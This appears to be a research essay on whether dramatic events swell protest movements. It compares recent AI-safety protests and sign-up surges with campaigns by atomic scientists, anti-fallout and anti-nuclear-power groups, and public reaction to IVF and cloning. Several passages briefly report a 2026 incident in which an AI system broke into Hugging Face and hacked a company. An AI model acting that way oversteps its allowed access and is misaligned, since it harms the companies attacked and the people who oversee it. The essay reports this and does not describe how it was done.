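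Some of the people who joined that week had probably been moving towards joining since July. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, told the Guardian that her alarm had grown all summer, first because of the Hugging Face break-in and then because of Coxon. She joined Pull The Plug, a British group that disrupts industry events. Researchers who attributed her decision to the latest news would credit Coxon and miss the effect of the break-in.

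Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is a useful comparison because he was much better known than Coxon and no AI break-in had preceded it. Six months later, about 20 people attended PauseAI UK's protest, according to a commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK*. Hinton may have persuaded many people who had no group to join, since PauseAI was only a few months old. Still, a warning from a respected insider evidently isn't enough to produce a large protest.

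### Argument first, then an event

For some activists, a milestone made an old worry feel urgent. Guido Reichstadter, who campaigns against AI companies in San Francisco, first thought about the dangers of very powerful AI in college. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), his fears became more concrete when ChatGPT came out, and he moved to the city's protest scene in 2024. ChatGPT may have been decisive for him, but it would have meant something different if he had never considered those dangers before.

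Others joined without an event prompting them. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a maths teacher who became a founding director of PauseAI Australia describes joining after reading about the risk and discussing it privately. The teacher began contacting politicians in early 2025. These accounts come from people who chose to share them, so they show that both routes exist but not which is more common.

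People will also take a small step, such as signing a letter, without a recent shock. By late 2025, 108,738 people had signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. In August 2026 campaigners used the summer's incidents to collect more signatures. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) opened with an AI system hacking a company and called on the European Union to seek a temporary pause. It also called for better data protection and for AI that served the public instead of investors, so people could have signed it because of several different worries.

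### The size of the protests

Protests provide a longer record than PauseAI's sign-ups, and reporters can check the numbers themselves. The table combines Foot's account with Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), and Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

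| Date | City | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 | Foot |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London | About 300 | Transformer |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200, by the organiser's count | Financial Express |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | About 400 | Financial Express |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
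| 21 November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" | Anews |

Most of the visible growth came before the public knew about the break-in. The July march in San Francisco took place on the day the attack began, five days before Hugging Face disclosed it. The smallest 2026 protest in the table came about a week after Coxon's warning, when interest should have been near its peak. It took place on a Thursday morning outside a business conference, so the time and place probably affected turnout more than the news did.

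The attendance counts are unreliable. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives about half the table's figure for the July march. Estimates for the London march in February vary even more. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 people, while Infotechzy's *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026) put it at a couple of hundred. Pull The Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion after the march. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". A far less sympathetic writer, in The Spectator's *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (2026), counted 100 at the opening rally of what seems to be the same march.

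*One year of PauseAI UK* claims that attendance at the group's protests has doubled about every seven months. Total attendance did grow from about 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026, doubling every 6.9 months. But about half of the marchers in February 2026 came with Pull The Plug, a group that had not existed a year earlier. With only PauseAI's 150 marchers included, attendance doubled about every nine months, and the commenter who separated the two groups doubted that the growth was exponential at all. Turnout was about the same in May 2024 as in November 2023, and lower than expected in February 2025, though AI systems kept improving throughout.

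The lack of growth in those months fits poorly with PauseAI UK's theory of recruitment. The group assumes that people need different amounts of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI, and that these amounts follow a bell curve. As AI improves, the evidence accumulates and more people become worried. The theory could well describe who becomes worried, but attendance also depends on who organises a march, what else is on that day, and whether other groups bring their members.

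If the seven-month trend had continued, February's 300 marchers would have become about 700 by 21 November, or about 350 if we count only PauseAI's half of the February crowd. A November turnout of "hundreds" fits either number, so we can't tell from it whether the summer's events accelerated the growth. In Croatia, nobody had yet organised a protest against AI by October, according to Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*.

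Many people at these protests also had concerns other than transformative AI. At the February march, Transformer's reporter met illustrators who objected to companies copying their work, people worried about how much water data centres use, and one man who feared human extinction. The marchers the reporter asked hadn't been following that week's biggest AI news, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. People who don't follow AI news are unlikely to have joined because of a particular milestone.

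Concern about new data centres may recruit more people than concern about superintelligence. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity that opposes new data centres, told the Guardian that its list of supporters had grown from 400 to 4,000. Pull The Plug, which focuses on the harms AI already causes and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how people use it, had about 300 members.

### How many volunteers will stay

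PauseAI has not published figures on how many of its new volunteers are still active. If one in ten of the 681 people who joined in Coxon's week were still active after a year, that would be 68 people, or four for each country in the confederation. Four reliable organisers could make a difference to a small national group, but they would not be a mass movement. The news may also have affected existing members. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the Guardian that many volunteers had suddenly started giving much more of their time.

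Campaigners expect most of a surge to pass. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes describe a "moment of the whirlwind", a term from the social movement writers Mark and Paul Engler for a brief period when far more people take part than a movement can normally mobilise. They argue that only an existing organisation with local groups and a clear demand ready can turn such a moment into political change. They were writing to raise money, which gave them an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible and would help explain why Hinton's warning in 2023 had so little visible effect on protests.

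PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and its money was due to run out in October 2026, just after the largest surge in its history. It was still organising marches in London in November, but with so little money it may have struggled to find useful work for hundreds of newcomers, and volunteers tend to leave when they have nothing to do.

Others leave because they want to do more than the group allows. Reichstadter met a fellow activist, Sam Kirchner, through PauseAI, and the two bonded over direct action, which PauseAI forbids. Fournes calls such tactics "extremely counterproductive" because they let AI companies portray their critics as criminals. Pull The Plug sees direct action as a way to give frightened people something to do. Sudden alarm will bring in both kinds of people, and no single group can satisfy them all.

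A mass movement would need a much larger surge than any so far. PauseAI UK imagines a million people marching in Westminster after an AI catastrophe. The commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* calculated that even if protests kept doubling in size every seven months, they would reach only about 10,000 people by early 2029, so the catastrophe would have to multiply attendance by 100. In Coxon's week, PauseAI's sign-ups rose to about 14 times their level in the weeks before the break-in, and signing up is easier than travelling to a march.

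### Money and people for building AI

Milestones also persuade people that AI is worth building. Two days after AlphaGo finished its match with Lee Sedol, the South Korean government announced that it would spend about 1 trillion won (roughly $860 million) on AI over five years. *Nature* reported that the country's president credited the "AlphaGo shock" with showing Koreans how important AI was. Governments rarely draw up such plans in two days, so the match probably sped up or enlarged a plan that officials were already considering.

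People often make a similar claim about China. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google's Chinese business, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into its space programme. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

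The Wuzhen match probably mattered less than its timing suggests. Officials must have spent more than two months on the national plan, and they had barred live broadcasts of the match, which limited its effect on the public. Lee Sedol's earlier defeat is more likely to have influenced the plan because it left sixteen months for drafting. AlphaGo may have raised the government's ambitions for AI, but China had already named AI a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, eight months before the Lee Sedol match.

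ChatGPT had a faster effect on investors. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI less than eight weeks after the release, though it had been funding the company since 2019. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, which is 42,000 times what PauseAI spent in three years. Total private investment in AI fell slightly in 2023, so at first ChatGPT mostly changed which AI companies investors chose.

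Far more people went to work for AI companies than for safety organisations. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, while the whole field of AI safety added about 700 people in three years. Some of OpenAI's hiring came before ChatGPT, and some of its new staff work on safety, but the difference is too large for either fact to explain.

The effect on students was mixed. By 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI degree, only a few years old, had become its second most popular undergraduate subject. But a Computing Research Association survey that autumn found that most of the US computing departments that responded had fewer undergraduates than a year earlier. ChatGPT may have attracted some students to AI while convincing others that machines would soon do the programming jobs they wanted.

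Some people who enter AI safety go on to work in the AI industry. Hindustan Times notes that some people trained by MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, join companies such as Anthropic or start their own. Many of them will work on making AI safer, but their work may also make a company's products better and easier to sell. People in the industry also support campaigns. AI workers joined the July march in San Francisco, and Pull The Plug's organisers say that their anonymous backer works in the AI industry.

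## Who campaigned on atomic weapons before Hiroshima, and who after?

Only 70 people signed the best-known protest against dropping an atomic bomb on Japan, and all of them worked for the project that built it. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, a federation of scientists' groups grew to about 3,000 members, and a campaign for world government grew to more than 40,000. The bombing seems to have drawn more people into campaigning than decades of warnings had. But the war and much of the secrecy also ended that month, so the bombing may explain only part of this growth.

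### Moonshine

Atomic weapons were a familiar idea long before anyone could build one. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a suitable detonator. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) found that eminent scientists had argued about releasing the atom's energy for about four decades before learning how.

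Most physicists thought atomic energy was impractical. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use it "with the means at present at our disposal" was talking moonshine. He was right about the experiments he had in mind, though people now quote the remark as a blunder. His colleagues had split atoms by firing positively charged particles at them. The nucleus of an atom is also positively charged, so it repelled the particles, and only about one in a million hit it, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development. Accelerating the other 999,999 used thousands of times more energy than the one hit released. Albert Einstein, who shared Rutherford's doubts, compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds.

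Two days after Rutherford's speech, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) told New Zealand readers that experiments had proved hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine. This was a stronger claim than Rutherford's, because the report left out his qualification about present means, which turned out to be the important part of his statement.

### Szilard's secret

Rutherford's remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power. While walking through London that autumn, he thought of using neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can enter an atom's nucleus without being repelled. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, one split atom would lead to two, then four, then eight. By the eightieth doubling, about a trillion trillion atoms would be splitting at once, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

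Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and his first guess, beryllium, was wrong. British physicists weren't interested, and he told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried but failed to raise £2,000 for him to test the elements one by one. Szilard had read Wells and understood what a chain reaction might lead to, so in 1934 he patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. At the end of 1938, after years without finding the right element, he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. A month later he learned that two German chemists had split uranium, and he cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

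Physicists at the time had no easy way to distinguish Szilard, who looks prophetic in hindsight, from other people with exciting ideas about atomic energy. He was new to their field and was proposing a reaction that nobody had seen, in an element where it doesn't happen.

Around 1 February 1939 Szilard proposed to Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee at Columbia University, that physicists keep their work on uranium to themselves. Fermi answered "Nuts!" If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, written by campaigners against superintelligent AI, gives a fuller version, in which Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote when people may die of it. Fermi and Rabi agreed on the odds but disagreed about how likely a disaster must be before anyone should change what they are doing. People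 have the same disagreement when AI researchers put the risk of extinction at about 10%.

By March, experiments in New York and Paris had shown that uranium gives off extra neutrons when it splits. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to delay publication, and several American and British physicists agreed to join them. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway, and the agreement collapsed. On 22 April the team reported that each split released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5).

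Badash and colleagues describe what followed. On 24 April two German chemists wrote to their War Office about a possible explosive. On 26 April a British minister asked officials to obtain Belgian uranium. On 29 April the German education ministry held a conference on uranium, where participants decided to secure every stock in the country. Szilard had been right that publication would alert Germany, though so many laboratories were studying uranium that silence would probably have gained only a few months.

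### A bomb in the newspapers, and no protest

In 1939 the public could read about fission and its possible use in weapons. The *Washington Evening Star* reported the splitting of uranium on its front page two days after physicists announced it at a conference in the city. By 11 February *Science News Letter* had mentioned the possibility of explosives, while telling readers not to worry about the world being "blown to bits". In May the *New York Times* reported that a tiny amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the element, could blow a hole 100 miles wide and wipe out New York. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person could have known that such weapons were conceivable.

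Yet they found no vocal protest by any scientist that year and no organised opposition. They did find scientists who avoided working on the bomb for moral reasons, but most of them did so in 1942 or later. Scientific societies regarded public issues as outside their business, and the one American group with a social mission, the American Association of Scientific Workers, said nothing about the bomb.

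The first political campaign by atomic scientists asked the government to do more. In August 1939 Szilard drafted a letter for Einstein to send to President Roosevelt, warning that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a port. The letter asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep officials informed and help the researchers get uranium, but it didn't discuss whether anyone should build such a weapon. C. P. Snow, who edited the British magazine *Discovery*, had decided that building one posed "no ethical problem", because every large laboratory could get the same results and America had to be first.

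### The Franck Report and the petition

By 1945 the American bomb project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. Germany surrendered in May. On 1 June a committee advising President Truman recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When scientists in Chicago heard about this, some formed their own committee under the physicist James Franck, as Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) explains.

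Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued that a surprise attack would ruin the chances of an international agreement and start an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. The seven signatories described themselves as a small group aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They could do little to inform the public, because the report was secret and they could have gone to prison under the Espionage Act for showing it to an outsider. According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the president's committee reconsidered the question on 21 June and kept to its earlier advice.

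Szilard had already tried to reach Truman that spring through James Byrnes, the future secretary of state, who refused to pass on his memorandum. In July he wrote a petition. The first version, in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all at that stage of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. To attract more support, Szilard rewrote it to allow an attack if Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. The new version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), carries 70 names including his own, only 11 more than the first. Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before Hiroshima, according to the introduction to another copy, *Szilard Petition* (Szilard, 1945).

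Many more scientists wanted a warning of some kind than signed a petition for one. On 12 July the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, asked 150 of its scientists how the United States should use the bomb. Only 15% chose whatever use would be most effective militarily, and 83% chose one of three kinds of demonstration. The most popular option, with 46%, was a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a chance to surrender, which some respondents may have taken to mean an attack on a small target.

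They had reason to be careful. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with its signers' job titles, thinks the lists were probably meant for retaliation.

### Disbelief, secrecy and loyalty

Disbelief explains most of the silence before 1940. Even physicists who thought a bomb was possible in principle expected the next generation to build it. In April 1939 Niels Bohr told colleagues that separating enough uranium-235 "would take the entire efforts of a country". His estimate was reasonable, but he didn't expect a country to make the effort. Disbelief became harder after two physicists in Birmingham calculated in 1940 that a bomb needed a few kilograms of uranium-235 instead of tons, and after Fermi ran the first chain reaction in December 1942. It can't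 explain why so few people signed the final petition in July 1945, which is dated the day after the first successful test.

Secrecy took effect in the United States in mid-1940. It kept the public out of the argument entirely and made it difficult for insiders to take part. Staff at one site knew little about the work at others, and Szilard had to send copies of his petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and hope they would circulate them. Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, discouraged circulating the petition there.

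Loyalty to the war effort, and fear of Germany in particular, stopped some people from objecting even when they could. Volney Wilson, a physicist in Chicago, did some early calculations on chain reactions and then asked to be taken off the work. He changed his mind after the attack on Pearl Harbor and eventually went to Los Alamos. Franck and colleagues say that fear of a German bomb was the main reason American scientists had pushed for their own. If so, Germany's defeat should have changed their behaviour, and to some extent it did. The report and the petition both appeared within ten weeks of the surrender, but hardly anyone resigned. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in late 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up its bomb project, is the only scientist known to have quit for reasons of conscience before Hiroshima. The others were still at war with Japan and close to solving a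 problem that fascinated them.

### The reluctant lobby

Within weeks of the bombings, scientists at Chicago, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge had formed associations. About a thousand people began to organise, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message*. Nearly all the founders were junior scientists in their twenties and thirties. Some of them, led by the Los Alamos physicist Willie Higinbotham, went to Washington to explain atomic energy to members of Congress. *Newsweek* called them the "reluctant lobby".

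The local groups joined together that autumn in what became the Federation of American Scientists. It had some 3,000 members at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*, while the federation's *Our History* gives nearly 2,500 by 1948. Many more people agreed with it than joined, and the encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists* says about 90% of the project's scientists supported its mission.

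From the start, the federation opposed the May-Johnson bill, which the government backed in October 1945. The bill would have put atomic energy under a commission of civilians and military officers. It would also have punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, worth about $150,000 today (Garisto, *December 1945*). Many physicists thought this threatened their discipline. They helped defeat the bill, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a civilian commission instead.

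This was the movement's clearest success, but it complicates any claim that horror at Hiroshima created the movement. A physicist could join because he feared for humanity, because he didn't want to go to prison for discussing his research, or both. The scientists' influence was also limited. The final law allowed the death penalty for passing atomic secrets with intent to harm the United States, whereas the bill's maximum penalty had been ten years in prison.

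The standard history of these campaigns, Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope*, covers only 1945 to 1947. According to the Nuclear Museum, Smith had been assistant editor of the movement's magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She therefore knew many of the people she wrote about and was probably sympathetic to them. She credited the federation with protecting scientists' rights in the 1950s, after its larger hopes had failed.

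### What the small network made possible

The scientists could organise quickly because some of them had been arguing about the bomb since June. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, became editor of the *Bulletin*. According to an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, the University of Chicago's president, Robert Hutchins, provided $10,000 for the magazine and a conference on atomic weapons, including $1,000 of his own money. Szilard and Einstein founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a small group of famous scientists who raised money and publicised the danger.

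Several of the petition's signers also took on important roles. John Simpson became the first chairman of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago. Katharine Way co-edited *One World or None* (1946), a book of warnings by leading scientists that sold about 100,000 copies. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who designed the *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock, was married to another signer, Alexander Langsdorf, who had avoided going to Los Alamos.

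Without these people, there would probably still have been a scientists' movement. Federation of American Scientists describes many of the local groups as having sprung up spontaneously, and all the sites had plenty of worried scientists who had never signed anything. But it might have taken longer to find its arguments. The Franck Report had already set out the case for international control, including the claim that other countries would need only three or four years to catch up. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.)

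### Public opinion and world government

The public learned about the bomb almost at once, and in August 1945, 85% of Americans polled by Gallup approved of using atomic bombs on Japanese cities. In a *Fortune* poll that autumn, under 5% said the United States should not have used the bomb at all, and 23% wished it had quickly dropped many more before Japan could surrender.

Franck and colleagues had predicted that once Americans understood atomic weapons, they would support all attempts to make their use impossible. They were wrong about how the public would judge Hiroshima but partly right about how it would view future atomic weapons. People could be glad that the bomb had ended the war and still fear the next one. In a 1946 Gallup poll, Americans favored, by 54% to 24%, making the United Nations a world government that controlled the armed forces of every country, including the United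 States.

The world government movement started before Hiroshima, but this fear made it grow. In Britain, Federal Union had about 12,000 members by 1940. Emery Reves published *The Anatomy of Peace*, an argument for world law, in June 1945, before he knew about the bomb. After Hiroshima, Einstein recommended the book and it became a bestseller. In 1947 several American groups merged to form the United World Federalists, which had about 47,000 members two years later, perhaps fifteen times as many as the scientists' federation ever had.

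Reves made the same argument in September as in June. The bomb gave people a reason to read it, but two world wars and the failure of the League of Nations had also prepared them to agree. The polls also make the movement look stronger than it was. Gallup's results imply that for every member of the United World Federalists, around a thousand adults wanted something very like its main aim.

### Decline by 1950

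The scientists' main goal after 1946 was international control of atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on it. In November 1949 the council of the Federation of American Scientists admitted that the two governments were no closer to agreement than they had been more than two years earlier, and that further talks on atomic weapons alone offered little hope. The federation soon lost its permanent office in Washington and did not have another until 1974. In 1969 its annual budget was about $7,000.

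Downs attributed much of the decline in public attention to discouragement and boredom. The atomic scientists had plenty to discourage them, but the Cold War also made campaigning dangerous. Congressional committees and the FBI investigated scientists who had supported international control, and a physicist who lost his security clearance could lose his job. After the Korean War began in June 1950, support for world government looked disloyal, and several states withdrew resolutions in favour of it. Many people therefore went quiet without necessarily becoming less worried.

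The growing danger did not revive the movement. The Soviet bomb of 1949 made a war with atomic weapons on both sides possible for the first time. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the explosion destroyed a Pacific island. The largest protests did not come in these years, which suggests that people were not responding mainly to the size of the danger.

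### Fallout

The second wave of campaigning began after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crew member died that September. Local groups in Tokyo began a petition against hydrogen bombs, which gathered more than 30 million signatures by the following summer, equal to about a third of Japan's population.

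Campaigns in the United States and Britain grew more slowly. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) started in 1957 and had about 25,000 members in 130 chapters by the summer of 1958. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in February 1958. It kept no national membership list in its early years, but by the early 1960s organisers claimed that about 100,000 people were at the end of its annual Easter march. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against bomb tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists, about 130 times as many as had signed Szilard's. Oregon State University's *Peace* describes the papers that include Pauling's petition.

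Bravo can't have been the only cause of organisations that started more than three years later. By then Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb, and scientists had found radioactive strontium from the tests in milk. Families could do nothing about a war that might never happen, but their children were already drinking the milk. In an April 1957 Gallup poll, 63% of Americans favoured ending US hydrogen bomb tests if every other country ended theirs.

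In 1963 the American, Soviet and British governments banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The campaigns then shrank, although testing continued underground and both superpowers went on building warheads. Far more people had joined because of fallout than because of the threat of war, and many of them left once governments had dealt with fallout. Local opposition to data centres could shrink in a similar way if companies solve the problems of noise and electricity bills.

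### Proof, openness or permission?

The bombing of Hiroshima proved to the public that the weapon worked, ended much of the secrecy around it, and made it respectable for scientists to speak publicly. Comparing three moments helps separate these effects.

| | Early 1939 | July 1945 | Early 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a bomb would work | Suggestive | Conclusive, but only for insiders | Conclusive for everyone |
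| Public discussion | Open | Forbidden | Mostly open |
| United States at war | No | Yes | No |
| Scientists campaigning for restraint | None organised | 70 signers | At least 1,000 |

Proof alone was not enough to make many scientists protest. In July 1945 those at Los Alamos and Chicago already knew more about the bomb than the public would learn in August, but few of them spoke out. The number who did rose at least fourteenfold within months, though the physics had hardly changed. By then they had seen reports of more than 100,000 deaths, which may have persuaded some people who had not been moved by calculations. But most of the increase probably came from peace and the end of secrecy, which allowed scientists to find one another and speak without seeming to help the enemy.

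Newspapers discussed atomic bombs freely in 1939, but that openness wasn't enough to make the public campaign against them. People probably needed proof that the bomb could be built, because few will give up their free time to prevent a weapon that leading physicists think might become a threat in their grandchildren's lifetimes.

Permission to speak is the hardest of the three to measure. In August 1945 the army published a technical account of the project, so scientists knew what they could safely discuss. Physicists had also become national heroes, and senators wanted to meet them. Permission seems to have mattered a good deal, because the movement shrank a few years later when FBI investigations made it riskier to speak, even though evidence of the weapons' danger was growing.

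Three moments are too few to settle the question. The war ended within days of the bombing, so nobody can say how many scientists would have organised if Japan had surrendered in July and the government had then announced that it had an unused bomb.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI companies develop their products partly in public. Anyone can try a chatbot, outside researchers test many of the systems, and the heads of leading companies signed a statement about extinction in 2023. In Szilard's time, reading a comparable statement would have required a security clearance. There is therefore no large secret whose release could start a movement in a single morning. Companies still keep their newest models to themselves for months, and Anthropic has withheld evidence about how fast its research is speeding up. But employees can usually warn the public in general terms, and those who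 do risk their careers and their shares in the company rather than prison.

Many of the atomic scientists had also joined the project only for the war. When the war ended, they returned to universities, where they could criticise the government without working for the people who made the bombs. AI researchers who speak out without quitting have to keep working for the people building the technology.

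Photographs of Hiroshima left no doubt that the bomb worked, but people who hear that an AI system has broken into a company can still argue that it was a badly run test. Most of them also know AI as something that helps with their homework or their job, while the bomb had no everyday use to weigh against its danger. The bomb destroyed two cities, and the rest of the world still had time to argue about what to do next. An AI accident that was equally hard to dismiss might be far smaller than the danger people fear, but if the worst predictions are right, nobody would be left to campaign after a full demonstration of that danger.

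## Have other movements needed an accident or a demonstration?

Some movements grew sharply after an accident or a demonstration. Others were already large before anything had gone wrong, and a few groups of scientists have restricted dangerous work because of an argument alone. Some disasters, including one of the worst of this century, led to little lasting action. An event seems to help a movement most when it already has organisers, and to matter least when a few specialists can easily remove the danger.

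### Flights that few people believed in

Orville and Wilbur Wright made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903, on a beach in North Carolina with five local people watching. Over the next two years they flew from a cow pasture near Dayton, Ohio, and in October 1905 they covered 24 miles in 39 minutes. Hardly any newspapers covered the flights. In January 1906 *Scientific American* doubted that the long flights had happened, arguing that American reporters would surely have found out about anything so sensational. If other editors reasoned the same way, each was treating the others' silence as evidence, much like the students in the smoke-filled room.

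The Wright brothers made their claims easier to doubt. They feared that competitors would copy their machine, so they stopped flying for two and a half years and refused to show it to anyone who hadn't signed a contract.

On 8 August 1908 Wilbur Wright flew for less than two minutes at a racecourse near Le Mans. French aviators who had called him and his brother bluffers apologised almost at once. A year later an air show at Reims drew several hundred thousand people. The aeroplane that convinced the French was a modified version of the brothers' 1905 model, so they were reacting to the sight of it rather than to a technical advance.

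People with a strong reason to check the Wright brothers' claims did not wait for the public flights in France. In 1906, *Scientific American* wrote to witnesses in Ohio and withdrew its earlier doubts, and the US Army signed a contract with the brothers six months before the French flights. The general public needed the demonstration to be convinced, but by then good evidence had been available for almost three years to anyone who wrote to the witnesses.

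### A test-tube baby and a cloned sheep

Nearly everyone who believed in the aeroplane was pleased about it. Demonstrations of two later inventions removed any doubt that they were possible, but opinion on whether anyone should use them went in opposite directions.

In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said that in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was against God's will. In the early 1970s, critics warned that nobody could know whether children conceived this way would be healthy. The first, Louise Brown, was born healthy in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978, after her parents had been trying to have a baby for nine years. In a poll that year, more than half of Americans said they would use IVF if they were married and could not have children otherwise.

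In February 1997, scientists near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly, an apparently healthy lamb cloned from an adult sheep. Within days, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters that cloning human beings would be wrong, and President Clinton soon barred federal funding for it. Most Americans had also opposed human cloning in 1993, when researchers first split human embryos, so Dolly probably hardened an existing opinion and made it more urgent.

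Both events surprised the public and raised the same religious and moral worries about making life in a laboratory. A likely reason for the difference is that many people knew a couple who wanted a child and couldn't have one, while hardly anyone knew someone who would benefit from cloning. In addition, the critics' main objection to IVF was about the child's health, and Louise Brown was born healthy. Dolly's birth made cloning people look much more feasible without resolving any of the objections to it.

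People who expect a striking AI milestone to make the public more cautious are therefore assuming that it will alarm people, as Dolly the cloned sheep did. A system that cured a common cancer would demonstrate transformative AI at least as clearly as one that broke into a bank's computers, and it might well make people want more AI.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down. By most estimates it did little harm to people's health, but the company and the regulators contradicted each other for days, and around 150,000 people left the area. At a rally afterwards, a factory worker with a pregnant wife and a 14-month-old baby said he hadn't known who to believe, according to The Sentinel, a local newspaper.

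The sociologist Edward Walsh studied the protest groups that formed around the plant. Many scholars in his field then thought that complaints explained very little about protest, because there are always enough unhappy people, and that movements grow when they get money, leaders and organisation. Walsh's 1981 study found that protest around Harrisburg had increased greatly after the accident. He called events of this kind, which give many people the same new complaint at once, "suddenly imposed grievances". But he also recognised that earlier organising in the region had mattered, as Koopmans and Duyvendak point out in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*.

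National opinion moved quickly. Before the accident about 60% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 30% opposed it, and immediately afterwards about 45% were on each side, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay from a research fellowship at Stanford. Support recovered after a few months, then fell again, partly because an official report on the accident brought a second wave of news coverage. (The essay also says that more than 20% of people had no opinion beforehand, which doesn't fit a split of 60 to 30, so its figures probably come from polls with different wording.)

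A vote in Austin, Texas, gives a rough measure of the accident's effect on opinion. In February 1979, nearly 60% of people there favoured the city's share in a nuclear project. Nine days after the accident, opponents of the project lost with 49% of the vote, according to The Dickinsonian, a Pennsylvania student newspaper. This suggests that opposition rose by about 9 points or more, though turnout or the local campaign might explain the change.

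The American movement against nuclear power was growing before any reactor accident in the country had attracted much attention. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had tried to occupy the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Many of them spent two weeks in custody, during which the group behind the occupation, the Clamshell Alliance, became famous. *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey, 1986) reports that about three dozen similar groups formed within a year. Their members seem to have been recruited by a protest, which a movement can organise for itself.

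A small group called Three Mile Island Alert had been meeting near the plant since 1977, and it grew quickly after the accident. In its May 1979 newsletter, seven weeks after the accident, the group told readers that they had helped collect more than 20,000 signatures and had made it possible for 4,000 people from central Pennsylvania to march in Washington (Three Mile Island Alert, 1979). It also listed 19 community groups with their organisers' telephone numbers. By July it was short of money and had to stop sending the newsletter to people who hadn't joined or subscribed.

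### Who joined, and who stayed at home

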